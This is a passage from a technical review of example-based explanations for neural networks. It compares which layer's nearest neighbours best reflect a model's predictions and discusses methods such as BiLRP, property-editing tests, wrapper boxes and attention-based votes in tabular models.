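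Burgert and colleagues' criticism probably also applies to the two studies of inner layers, since both used images with artificially transferred textures. But their own tests covered only final predictions, so they don't show what a given layer's neighbours share. The findings agree that these networks depend heavily on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape, and less on an object's overall outline. A user who assumes that two deep-layer neighbours match because they have the same overall outline may well be wrong.

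The pattern for everyday photographs may not hold in other fields. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on medical images, the drop in performance that most set these images apart came from removing colour, for instance on images of blood cells and skin. On aerial and satellite images, the network relied more on texture than in the other fields. Colour or texture helps determine the label in such tasks, so deep layers may keep that information.

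### Matching microscope images to named textures

Looking at neighbours helps only if a person can recognise what they share. Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021) worked with images that mean little to most people. In *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength*, they trained a ResNet-50 on 69,894 electron-microscope images of crystals of the explosive TATB to predict how much stress the material can bear. The crystals came from 30 batches made under different conditions.

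To name the features the network was using, the researchers searched for neighbours in another collection, the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 images in 47 classes such as dotted, braided and wrinkled. They passed both collections through the network, recorded the activations at the most important location in each image at five depths, and compared these vectors by Euclidean distance. For one crystal image, dotted and flecked textures appeared repeatedly among the nine nearest neighbours.

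The layer is adjustable in this method, and Palmer and colleagues got their best results from the deepest of the five layers. They do not report how they measured "best". Still, it would make sense for texture matches at the deepest layer to be useful here, because a crystal's strength plausibly depends on its surface and structure, and there are no object categories to learn.

Results for single images varied, so Palmer and colleagues also averaged the distances over all images from a batch. Some textures, like hubs, were close to every crystal image regardless of strength. To find the informative ones, they correlated each texture's score with the strength of the batches. Dotted textures had a correlation of 0.84 and braided ones −0.91. They take this to mean that stronger crystals look more dotted, perhaps because small pits give the glue between crystals more surface to hold. But the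 score in their formula is an average distance, so a positive correlation would mean stronger batches are further from dotted textures. They may have reversed the sign without mentioning it, but the formula as printed does not support their reading.

The texture images were not in the training data for predicting strength, so they are not example attributions. They help people name a similarity that would otherwise be hard to describe.

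### Changing one property at a time

In ordinary photographs, properties tend to occur together. Grass is green, has a fine texture and often surrounds dogs, so when neighbours share all three properties, we can't tell which one made them neighbours. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that classifiers attached to the early layers of vision transformers could partly separate objects from backgrounds in natural photographs, but did little better than chance on images designed to test specific shape cues, such as convex outlines. The early layers had apparently provided features that merely occur alongside objects in photographs. In most of the models, the middle layers gave the best results.

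Editing the image can separate such properties. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this for ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing patches of it with prototypes, which are patches of training images. Their network distinguished 200 species of birds using 2,000 prototypes. They made five edited versions of each image:

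- For hue, they shifted all the colours.
- For saturation, they blended the image with a greyscale copy.
- For contrast, they blended it with its average grey.
- For texture, they applied a filter that removes fine detail.
- For shape, they bent the image along a wave.

ProtoPNet turns the squared distance d between a patch and a prototype into a similarity score g = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The importance of a property is the score for the original image minus the score after that property is edited. Suppose the original distance is 0.1, which gives a score of 2.40. If shifting the hue increases the distance to 0.5, the score falls to 1.10, so hue has an importance of 1.30. If smoothing the texture increases the distance only to 0.12, the score falls to 2.23 and texture has an importance of about 0.16, so this match would depend mainly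 on colour.

The results sometimes contradicted what a person would guess. One prototype showed a bird's webbed red feet, but its score depended on hue and hardly on shape. Its best matches from other species also had red feet, whether webbed or not. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye but responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye, so it also matched birds with black eyes.

Nauta and colleagues also averaged the importance scores over all training images, giving more weight to images in which the prototype was clearly present. They cite extremely small p-values from a comparison of training and test images as evidence that these averages are reliable. They interpret these p-values as showing no significant difference, but small p-values in the test they used normally indicate a difference. The examples with feet and eyes support the method better.

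### Repeating the test at every layer

Nauta and colleagues compared embeddings at a single layer. Repeating their test at each layer would extend the method and turn the descriptions of the blue automobile into measurements:

1. Retrieve the input's neighbours at layer l and record their similarity to the input.
2. Make copies of the input, each with one property changed.
3. Compute each copy's embedding at layer l and its similarity to the same neighbours.
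4. Subtract this from the original similarity to get the fall for each property.
5. Measure the similarity of the original and the copies to random training examples as a control.

The control is necessary because similarities have different ranges at different layers. Suppose that at a shallow layer the neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the input, and random images average 0.95. If a change of hue lowers the neighbour's similarity to 0.97, it removes half of the neighbour's advantage over random images. At a deep layer, the neighbour might have a similarity of 0.90 and random images 0.10. If the same change lowers the neighbour's similarity to 0.86, the fall is twice as large but removes only 5% of the advantage. Dividing the fall by the advantage makes layers easier to compare.

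The edits also need to be comparable in strength, because a large shift in hue and a slight bend in shape would make any layer seem more sensitive to colour. Nauta and colleagues adjusted their edits until each one moved the embeddings by the same average amount. That works within one layer, but doing it separately at every layer would hide the differences between them. A deep layer that barely responds to colour would receive a much stronger change of hue, until it responded as much as a shallow layer does. A comparison across depths should therefore use the same edited images at every layer.

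Edits also change more than intended. Burgert and colleagues tested several filters on 800 photographs, including the type that Nauta and colleagues used for texture. By their measure, that type left 71% of the texture and 80% of the shape. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while preserving strong edges, also left 80% of the shape but only 52% of the texture. Nauta and colleagues used a much weaker setting, so these percentages do not apply directly to their images, but they do show that a fall in similarity after a "texture" edit may partly reflect a change in shape. Comparing two different edits of the same property, such as two ways of smoothing, is a useful check.

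### Splitting a similarity score over pairs of pixels

A property-change test can show that colour matters without showing where in the two images the match occurs. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method that locates the match by dividing the similarity of the two images among pairs of input features, one from each image.

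The idea is easiest to see in a network with a single linear layer, which multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W. The dot product of two embeddings is then

y(x, x′) = ⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ = Σᵢ Σᵢ′ ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ′⟩ xᵢ x′ᵢ′

Here xᵢ is feature i of the first input, x′ᵢ′ is feature i′ of the second, and Wᵢ is the column of weights that multiplies feature i. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, and is large if both features are strongly present and the layer responds to them similarly.

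For example, let W have one row, (2, 1), and let the inputs be x = (1, 3) and x′ = (2, 1). Both embeddings equal 5, so the similarity is 25. The formula divides it as follows:

| | Feature 1 of x′ | Feature 2 of x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of x | 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Feature 2 of x | 1 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 1 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |

The four contributions add up to 25. The largest one links feature 2 of the first input to feature 1 of the second, so the match can involve different positions in the two images.

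Deep networks are not linear, so BiLRP uses an existing technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts from one activation and divides its value among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP runs LRP on both images for every number m in the embedding, then multiplies the results for each pair of pixels and adds them up:

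Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ LRPₘ(x)ᵢ × LRPₘ(x′)ᵢ′

In a ReLU network without constant terms (biases), these contributions add up exactly to the similarity score. Most networks have biases, so in practice the sum is approximate. Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on an artificial task with a known answer, in which a network learned to count matching digits in two sequences. BiLRP identified the matches more accurately than three simpler methods.

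### What BiLRP showed at different layers

Eberle and colleagues then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They built a similarity score from the dot product at each of five depths. The deepest was layer 31, the last before the classifier if every convolution, ReLU and pooling step counts as a layer. They used two sets of faces and a set of illustrations from 15th- to 17th-century astronomy textbooks, and compared the explanations at layers 17 and 31.

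At layer 31, the similarity between two faces came mostly from the eyes or nose, and the similarity between two illustrations came mostly from a few lines. At layer 17, it came from much more of each image. Eberle and colleagues suspected that layer 31 had lost details needed to tell faces apart. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to identify the person or the type of illustration.

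| VGG-16 layer | Faces, 605 people | Faces, 61 people | Illustrations, 111 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 78% | 93% |
| 10 | 57% | 86% | 96% |
| 17 | 62% | 92% | 98% |
| 24 | 54% | 89% | 97% |
| 31 | 19% | 75% | 96% |

Layer 17 was the most accurate on all three, and accuracy fell severely at layer 31 for the larger set of faces. The explanations had therefore pointed to a real weakness, although these results are for trained classifiers, not for neighbours. ImageNet's categories do not require a network to tell people apart, so the result also shows what can happen when the user's question requires finer distinctions than the training labels do.

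In another experiment, on sports videos, Eberle and colleagues divided the average similarity of nearby frames by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. A high ratio should mean that the layer still matches frames of the same scene when the people in it move. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 2.43 at layer 17 and 4.00 at layer 31. But BiLRP showed that some of the similarity at layer 31 came from things that had not moved. In a clip of a corner kick, much of it came from the corner flag, and in a clip of a golfer, from a small red object in the grass. The rise in the ratio therefore overstates how well layer 31 matches scenes despite movement.

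BiLRP explains dot products, but EBE-DNN ranks neighbours by cosine similarity. *HiLRP* (2026), which explains vision transformers, deals with the same problem when it traces a cosine similarity back to the pixels of one image. Multiplying an embedding by a constant does not change the cosine, so the contributions would cancel out to zero if the calculation included the vectors' lengths. HiLRP therefore treats the lengths as fixed numbers. The equivalent step for BiLRP is to divide every contribution by the product of the two lengths. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have also applied BiLRP to models that compare texts.

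BiLRP can link the bonnets of two automobiles, but it does not separate their colour from their shape, which leaves some of the interpretation to the user. A property-change test can separate them, so the two methods work best together.

### When the similarity rests on irrelevant features

A model can retrieve neighbours with the right label for a bad reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for such cases in models trained without class labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

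One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. It gave pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients similar embeddings, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on both X-rays. A classifier built on these embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy overall, averaged over the two classes. On the more varied of the two sources of X-rays, its accuracy was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

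The general-purpose model CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of both photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every test image, CLIP's accuracy at telling eight types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched photographs of fish by the people in them. On a balanced set of fish photographs that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. A network trained with labels lost only 0.6 percentage points on trucks and 2.0 on fish, so the problem may be milder in ordinary classifiers.

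These errors are hard to notice in an example attribution. A doctor who sees ten X-rays with the correct diagnosis has no reason to suspect that the model matched their text annotations, and all ten would count as successes if measured by label agreement. Covering the text and measuring the similarity again would reveal the problem, and so would BiLRP.

Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired CLIP by removing the filters in an early layer that responded most to text. Its accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, matching the unmodified model's accuracy without the logo. A misleading match at a deep layer can therefore depend on features that the network computes much earlier.

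## Which layer's neighbours best reproduce the model's prediction?

In most image classifiers tested so far, neighbours from the last few layers best reproduce the network's predictions. Dong and colleagues concluded that middle layers do best, but they measured how often the neighbours' vote was correct. The vote can be correct more often than the network, in which case the two must disagree on some inputs.

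### Being correct and matching the network

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the neighbours' vote equals the true label, while label agreement is the share for which it equals the network's prediction. Suppose a network classifies 100 images and gets 90 right. The vote at layer A is correct on 86 of those 90 and on 6 of the other 10. The vote at layer B matches the network's prediction on all 100.

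| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the network is right (90 images) | 86 | 90 |
| Correct where the network is wrong (10 images) | 6 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 92 | 90 |
| Label agreement | 86 to 90 | 100 |

Layer A's neighbours disagree with the network on the 4 images that only the network classifies correctly and the 6 that only the neighbours classify correctly. Both are wrong on another 4 images, where they agree only if they predict the same wrong label. Layer A classifies more accurately, but layer B reproduces the network's predictions more faithfully. If the network classifies a truck as an automobile, layer B retrieves mostly automobiles, which at least match that prediction, whereas layer A may retrieve trucks, which cannot explain it.

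Accuracy still limits agreement. If the network's accuracy is a and the vote's accuracy is b, they agree on at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b| of the inputs. When both are 99% accurate, they agree on at least 98%. When both are 80% accurate, they could agree on anything from 60% to 100%, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that the neighbours match the network.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) report an extreme case in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They picked 100 CIFAR-10 images, typified by ostriches, on which ResNet18 networks settled on an answer in the early layers if the image was in the training set, but only in the last layers if it was new. The networks labelled 25% of these images correctly, while a vote among neighbours at layer 4 labelled 98% correctly. By the limits above, the vote matched the network on at most 27% of the images. The selection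 favours such disagreements, because an answer settles late when the neighbours at some earlier layer gave a different one, so a gain of this size would not carry over to ordinary images.

In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model was fitted to copy a network's estimates of medical insurance costs. It matched those estimates closely, scoring 0.92 where 1 is a perfect match, but did worse at predicting the actual costs.

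### Label agreement from the first layer to the last

Yadav and Chaudhuri measured label agreement directly. They took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from every class, and found each image's nearest training example by cosine similarity. They built a small convolutional network for MNIST and used a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer, for CIFAR-10.

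| Network | Layer | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First convolution | 0.962 |
| | Second convolution, with pooling | 0.977 |
| | Third convolution | 0.979 |
| | Fourth convolution, with pooling | 0.983 |
| | First fully connected layer | 0.995 |
| | Penultimate layer | 0.997 |
| | Output layer | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 0.328 |
| | End of the three groups of blocks | 0.756 |
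| | Penultimate layer, after average pooling | 0.877 |
| | Output layer | 0.881 |

Agreement rises with depth in both networks, and Yadav and Chaudhuri chose the last layer for this reason. Their last layer is the output layer, whose embedding is the list of class scores. Its neighbours match the model's prediction on one more image in 1,000 than the penultimate layer's neighbours on MNIST, and on four more on CIFAR-10. These differences could easily reverse with another 1,000 images, so the results support the penultimate layer about as well as the output layer.

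On CIFAR-10 they read the network at only four points, and nearly all of its convolutions lie between the first point and the second. The results clearly rule out the first convolution, but they did not test the middle of that network. Agreement rises from 0.756 to 0.877 across a step that consists of normalisation, ReLU and average pooling and adds no new filters, so how one summarises a layer's grids can evidently affect agreement a great deal.

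At an agreement of 0.88, about one CIFAR-10 image in eight has a neighbour whose label differs from the network's prediction. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, found much higher agreement when 30 neighbours voted. At least for the deepest of their three networks, the vote at the penultimate layer matched the network's prediction on nearly every test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Voting reduces the influence of any one odd or mislabelled neighbour. But the number of neighbours probably explains only part of the gap, since Baldock and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between 3, 10 and 30 neighbours. Cohen and colleagues also used a deeper Wide-ResNet, and agreement rose with network depth in their experiments.

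They interpret the match as evidence that networks classify by something close to a nearest-neighbour search in the embedding space. Their own controls weaken this interpretation, because two other simple classifiers fitted to the same embeddings, logistic regression and a support vector machine, matched the network about as well without voting among neighbours. Once the classes form separate clusters at the penultimate layer, almost any sensible classifier fitted there will make the same predictions.

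The match also depends on how the network was trained. Cohen and colleagues made a Wide-ResNet overfit by training it on part of the data without the usual safeguards, and the neighbours' vote shares moved away from the network's probabilities on test images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this began roughly when the network had memorised its training set. The kind of input matters too. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours at every layer and pooled their labels. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, most neighbours supported the network's label on ordinary test images, but not on images altered to fool it.

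Neighbours at the output layer almost always agree with the network's prediction, because two inputs with very similar class probabilities nearly always get the same label. When Baldock and colleagues took a vote among the 30 nearest neighbours by final class probabilities, the result differed from the network's prediction on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. Picking the layer with the highest agreement will therefore tend to select the output, where the neighbours may share nothing with the input except similar scores from the network.

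### Accuracy across 20 layers of ResNet18

Dong and colleagues judged EBE-DNN against the true labels. They trained a ResNet18 on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes), then ran EBE-DNN at every convolutional layer with several values of k. They compared its accuracy on 10,000 test images with the network's.

- On MNIST, the neighbours' vote was more accurate than the network at every layer except the shallowest, whatever the value of k. The middle layers did best.
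- On Fashion-MNIST, the middle layers again did best, and the vote beat the network from about layer 9 onwards.
- On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but fell sharply at layer 15.

Dong and colleagues chose 10 neighbours for CIFAR-10 as a compromise between accuracy and a list short enough to read, although the number of neighbours made little difference.

The EBE-DNN paper concludes that EBE-DNN matches or exceeds the network across datasets, "with middle layers delivering the best results". The claim about middle layers fits MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not CIFAR-10, where the two layers the paper singles out are the sixteenth and nineteenth of twenty. CIFAR-10 is the one hard dataset that both studies used, and both the accuracy and the agreement results on it point to the deeper layers.

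The studies seem to conflict on MNIST, but their different measures explain much of this. A vote that is more accurate than the network must disagree with it on at least as many images as the extra ones it gets right, so those improvements are, if anything, slight evidence against label agreement. The differences between layers are also likely to be small, since even the first convolution in Yadav and Chaudhuri's MNIST network reached 0.962.

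Dong and colleagues also compared the layers on the test images. With 20 layers and several values of k, the best combination will come first partly by luck, so its accuracy on those images will overstate its accuracy on new ones. It would be fairer to choose the layer on a separate set of images and then measure its accuracy once on the test set.

They also did not test the penultimate layer, the usual default. They read only the outputs of convolutions, and ResNet18's penultimate embedding comes after the last block's final addition and average pooling. A middle convolution that does better than layer 20 might still do worse than the penultimate layer.

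### Why easy images need fewer layers

Baldock and colleagues define a measure called prediction depth, which helps explain why middle layers do so well on easy datasets. An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer where the neighbours' vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. If the votes at successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is the fourth layer. The second layer doesn't qualify because the vote changes back to "cat" at the third.

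In ResNet18 networks trained on four datasets, average prediction depth, measured with 30 neighbours, was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by Street View House Numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Beyond an input's prediction depth, every layer's neighbours reproduce the network's prediction equally well. Many Fashion-MNIST images have many such layers, so label agreement gives little reason to prefer the deepest one.

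The depth at which an answer settles also varies within a dataset. Answers settled early for clear, typical images and late for confusing or mislabelled ones. Those that settled early were more likely to be correct and to match the answers of other networks trained on different samples of the data. An average such as 0.877 therefore covers many images for which an earlier layer would have done just as well, and a smaller group for which even the penultimate layer may fail. On ImageNet, where neighbours share the input's class only near the output of ResNet152, a middle layer would probably do badly on both measures.

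*Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that in language models some intermediate layer beats the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. These tasks test how useful the embeddings are for other purposes, such as sorting or matching texts, so the results do not show which layer's neighbours reproduce the model's own output.

### A possible cause of the drop at layer 15

Oddly, accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapses at layer 15 and recovers at layer 16. Dong and colleagues suggest that the embeddings at layer 15 generalise across classes, but this restates the drop more than it explains it. ResNet18's architecture may explain both changes, though nobody appears to have tested this.

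In PyTorch's code, each ResNet block passes its input x through two convolutions to produce a correction F(x), then adds x back and sends x + F(x) to the next block. In three of ResNet18's blocks the grids shrink, so an extra convolution resizes x before the addition. If convolutions are counted in the order of this code, the three extra ones are layers 8, 13 and 18. Dong and colleagues list the same layers as downsampling, so their numbering probably follows the same order. In this numbering, layer 15 is the second convolution of its block, and its output is only the correction F(x). Layers 16 and 19 are the first convolutions of their blocks, so their input is the full sum from the previous block.

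A small example shows how a correction alone could retrieve the wrong class. Each embedding has two numbers, and the input is an automobile.

| | x | Correction F(x) | Sum x + F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (automobile) | (5, 1) | (0.1, 0.4) | (5.1, 1.4) |
| Training automobile | (5, 1.2) | (0.4, 0.1) | (5.4, 1.3) |
| Training truck | (1, 5) | (0.1, 0.5) | (1.1, 5.5) |

The training automobile has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the input when the sums are compared, and the truck has 0.45. Comparing the corrections instead gives 0.47 for the automobile and 1.00 for the truck. A search at the second convolution does not use x, even though the class is obvious from it.

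*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) provides some indirect evidence that adjacent layers can differ a lot simply because one lies inside a residual block and the other does not. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, embeddings taken after a residual addition resembled those taken after other additions more than they resembled embeddings from inside the blocks.

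If the conjecture is right, layers 3, 5, 10 and 20 should show drops as well, because they are also second convolutions in blocks that add back their input unchanged. Dong and colleagues, however, single out only layer 15. A simple test would be to retrieve neighbours from the sum that follows layer 15. If accuracy recovered there, the drop would be due to where in the block the activations are read, not to the layer's depth. Baldock and colleagues read their ResNet18 blocks only at these sums, so their results cannot show whether the drop exists inside the blocks.

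### Agreement and accuracy measured side by side

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured both quantities at each layer of a newer kind of model. A tabular foundation model reads a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the rest, without training on that table. The labelled rows take the place of training examples. For TabICLv2, the researchers took a vote among the five nearest labelled rows by cosine similarity and averaged the results over 49 datasets.

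| Layer of TabICLv2 | Label agreement | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.837 |
| 9 | 0.924 | 0.847 |
| 12 (last) | 0.936 | 0.857 |

The model's own accuracy is 0.864. Both measures are highest at the last layer here, and both rise gradually with depth, apart from a few tiny dips. Neighbours found by Euclidean distance among the raw inputs agree with the model on 81.7% of the rows, and agreement is about 12 percentage points higher at the last layer.

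The neighbours at TabICLv2's last layer match its prediction on 0.936 of the rows, barely more than the 0.934 on which TabPFNv2, a rival model with a different design, gives the same answer as TabICLv2. Two good classifiers agree on most inputs because both are usually right, so agreement on the inputs that the network gets wrong is more informative. In the example of 100 images, layer B matches all 10 of the network's errors, while layer A matches at most 4.

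Agreement can also be high by chance when one label is very common. In one of the 49 datasets, 93% of the rows belong to a single class. Two classifiers that each gave that label 93% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 87% of the rows. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If p is 0.90 and c is 0.87, κ is only 0.23. With ten equally common classes, c is about 0.10, and the same p gives a κ of 0.89. Biloš and colleagues call a simple rule a faithful stand-in for the model only if κ is at least 0.8 and the accuracies are similar, because a rule can match the model's accuracy while getting different examples right. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have balanced classes, so chance inflates Yadav and Chaudhuri's figures only slightly.

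An explanation built from these neighbours can match the model's label but mislead readers about how confident the model is. With five neighbours, the vote share for a class can only be a multiple of 0.2. At the last layer of TabICLv2, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers was 0.115 for the vote and 0.042 for the model.

### A model whose last layer is a poor choice

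TabPFNv2 is a clear exception to the rule that the last layers reproduce the prediction best. Five neighbours from its last layer agree with its predictions on only 56% of the rows, compared with 81% for neighbours among the raw inputs. Using cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance does not help.

The reason seems to lie in how the model uses its labelled rows. TabPFNv2 is a transformer, a network whose layers contain attention: for each row, the model computes a set of weights that determine how much it takes from every other row. At the tenth of its twelve layers, which Biloš and colleagues call layer 9 because they count from 0, these weights suddenly concentrate on a few labelled rows. The researchers used them for a weighted vote:

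p(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ × 1[yᵢ = c]

Here αᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ is the weight on labelled row i in attention head h. There are H = 6 heads in parallel, each with its own set of weights. The term 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if row i has the label c and 0 otherwise. This is an example attribution in the strict sense, and its weights come from the model's own computation rather than a separate search for neighbours.

The vote gives the same label as TabPFNv2 on 87% of the rows, and its class shares correlate with the model's probabilities at 0.89 on average. The vote is about 5 percentage points less accurate than the model. Replacing the attention weights in that layer with equal ones reduced the model's accuracy from 87% to 49%, about the same as always predicting the most common label. The model's predictions therefore depend on this attention, although later steps also contribute, especially when there are many classes.

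The distance between two embeddings at the previous layer explains about half of the variation in the attention weights. The model has learned its own measure of similarity, which neither Euclidean distance nor cosine similarity fully captures. Low agreement between a layer's neighbours and the model's prediction may therefore mean that the chosen distance doesn't match the model's measure, even when the layer is close to where the prediction forms.

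### Wrapper boxes: letting the examples make the prediction

A developer can avoid the question of whether the retrieved examples agree with the model by using those examples to produce the user's answer. The wrapper boxes of Su and colleagues do this by replacing a trained language model's output layer with a transparent classifier on the penultimate embedding. If this classifier is a nearest-neighbour vote, the k retrieved examples determine the answer.

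Su and colleagues tried this with three language models on two tasks. The ToxiGen task is to decide whether a statement is toxic, and the e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | ToxiGen accuracy | Change with neighbours | e-SNLI accuracy | Change with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.9% | +0.7 | 90.3% | +0.1 |
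| DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | +1.0 | 91.8% | −0.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 0.0 | 90.9% | −0.6 |

The changes are in percentage points, and none exceeds one point. Transparency therefore cost very little accuracy on these tasks.

Two classifiers can have similar accuracy but give different answers. Replacing DeBERTa's output layer with a decision tree lowered accuracy on ToxiGen by only 0.2 points, but the share of toxic statements caught fell by 12 points. About a quarter of the statements are toxic, so the tree must have missed toxic statements that DeBERTa caught, equal to roughly 3% of all statements, and made up for nearly all of these errors by labelling more harmless statements correctly. The two therefore disagree on at least one statement in twenty, and presenting the tree's examples as an explanation of DeBERTa would be wrong for those statements.

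The training examples determine a wrapper box's answer, so removing enough of them is certain to change it. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, which could help someone contest a decision. With a nearest-neighbour vote on DeBERTa's embeddings, they found such a set for every test input. The median size was 211 examples on ToxiGen and about 78 on e-SNLI. However, this search does not retrain DeBERTa, so the removed examples still influence the embeddings. Yadav and Chaudhuri did retrain the network in their removal experiment, and removing the neighbours had no clear effect.

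Transparent classifiers also differ in how readable their explanations are. Su and colleagues tested one that groups the training set into as many clusters as there are classes and gives each input the label of the nearest cluster. With two or three clusters, its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original models'. But each prediction depends on thousands of examples, and flipping a prediction on ToxiGen required removing a median of 6,377. The classifier works because the penultimate embeddings already separate the texts by class, which is also why no single example in a cluster explains much about the prediction.

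For a wrapper box, accuracy is the right basis for choosing a layer, because the neighbours don't have to match a second model's answers. Su and colleagues used only the penultimate layer, but the method doesn't require it. If a developer gives users EBE-DNN's vote instead of ResNet18's output, EBE-DNN becomes a wrapper box, and Dong and colleagues' accuracy results apply directly. On MNIST, a developer could choose a middle layer without losing accuracy, but on CIFAR-10, moving from layer 16 to layer 15 would noticeably reduce it.

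## Do neighbours from a given layer explain the model, and do they help people?

Neighbours from the penultimate layer mostly depend on what the network has learned, but there is little evidence that individual neighbours cause its predictions. In user studies, plain nearest neighbours have often failed to help people notice a model's mistakes. These studies all searched for neighbours at a single deep layer, so they do not show whether another layer would work better.

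### Three minimum tests

Hanawa and colleagues propose three tests that any explanation by similar examples should pass. The randomisation test concerns faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The two class tests concern plausibility, or how much sense the explanation makes to the reader.

- **Randomisation:** Rank all training examples by their similarity to an input, once using the trained network and once using an untrained network with random weights. The two rankings should be almost unrelated.
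- **Same class:** The most similar training example should have the label that the network predicts.
- **Same subclass:** Merge the original classes at random into two large classes, and train the network on those alone. If it correctly puts a cat in the first large class, the most similar training example should also be a cat, even if frogs belong to that class too.

These tests used six datasets of images, texts and tables, with 500 test inputs each time. The table gives the average results for cosine similarity. "All hidden layers" means one long vector that joins the embeddings of every hidden layer. A gradient describes how the loss on one example changes as the model's weights change.

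| What is compared | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Fails | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Penultimate layer | Passes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers | Fails | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradients | Passes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The penultimate layer is much better than raw inputs at matching the class, but hardly better at matching the subclass. Adding the other hidden layers recovers some of the lost detail, but apparently makes the neighbours depend less on the model. The results for individual networks mostly contradict the trade-off between detail and faithfulness that this suggests.

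| Dataset and network | Correlation with random network: penultimate | Correlation with random network: all hidden layers | Same subclass: penultimate | Same subclass: all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
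| TREC (questions) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Vehicle (table) | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Segment (table) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

More than three quarters of the average gain in subclass matching comes from the two CIFAR-10 networks. For both, the ranking from all hidden layers is almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a random network. The failures come from MNIST and Segment, where the penultimate layer already matched the subclass about 90% of the time.

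MNIST and Segment are also the datasets where comparing raw inputs works best. The most similar raw input had the predicted label for 94% of MNIST images and 91% of Segment rows, compared with about 30% of CIFAR-10 images. A random network probably preserves much of the similarity between raw inputs, and training may not change those similarities much if they already separate the classes. A high correlation may therefore be due more to an easy dataset than to an explanation that ignores the model.

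The cutoff for passing is also somewhat arbitrary. Hanawa and colleagues failed measures whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on at least one dataset, so the penultimate layer passes even though its correlation on Segment is 0.60. The correlation is also calculated over the whole ranked training set, but a user sees only the first few examples. Two rankings can broadly agree on which images are similar and still have different images in their top ten.

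For MobileNetV2, joining the layers worked well on all three tests. The most similar example had the predicted class for 97% of inputs and the right subclass for 71%, compared with 54% for gradients. The penultimate layer matched the subclass for 32%, not far above the 20% expected from picking a random example out of five merged classes. Hanawa and colleagues first pre-trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the full training set, which may complicate these results. If they used the ten original labels, the networks had already learned the subclasses.

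A list of examples is harder to get right than a single one. When Hanawa and colleagues joined all of MobileNetV2's hidden layers, the ten most similar examples all shared the input's subclass for only 16% of inputs. This almost never happened with the penultimate layer alone. They did not test any middle layer separately, so the gain might come from one or two of the layers.

### Why a same-class test can hide errors

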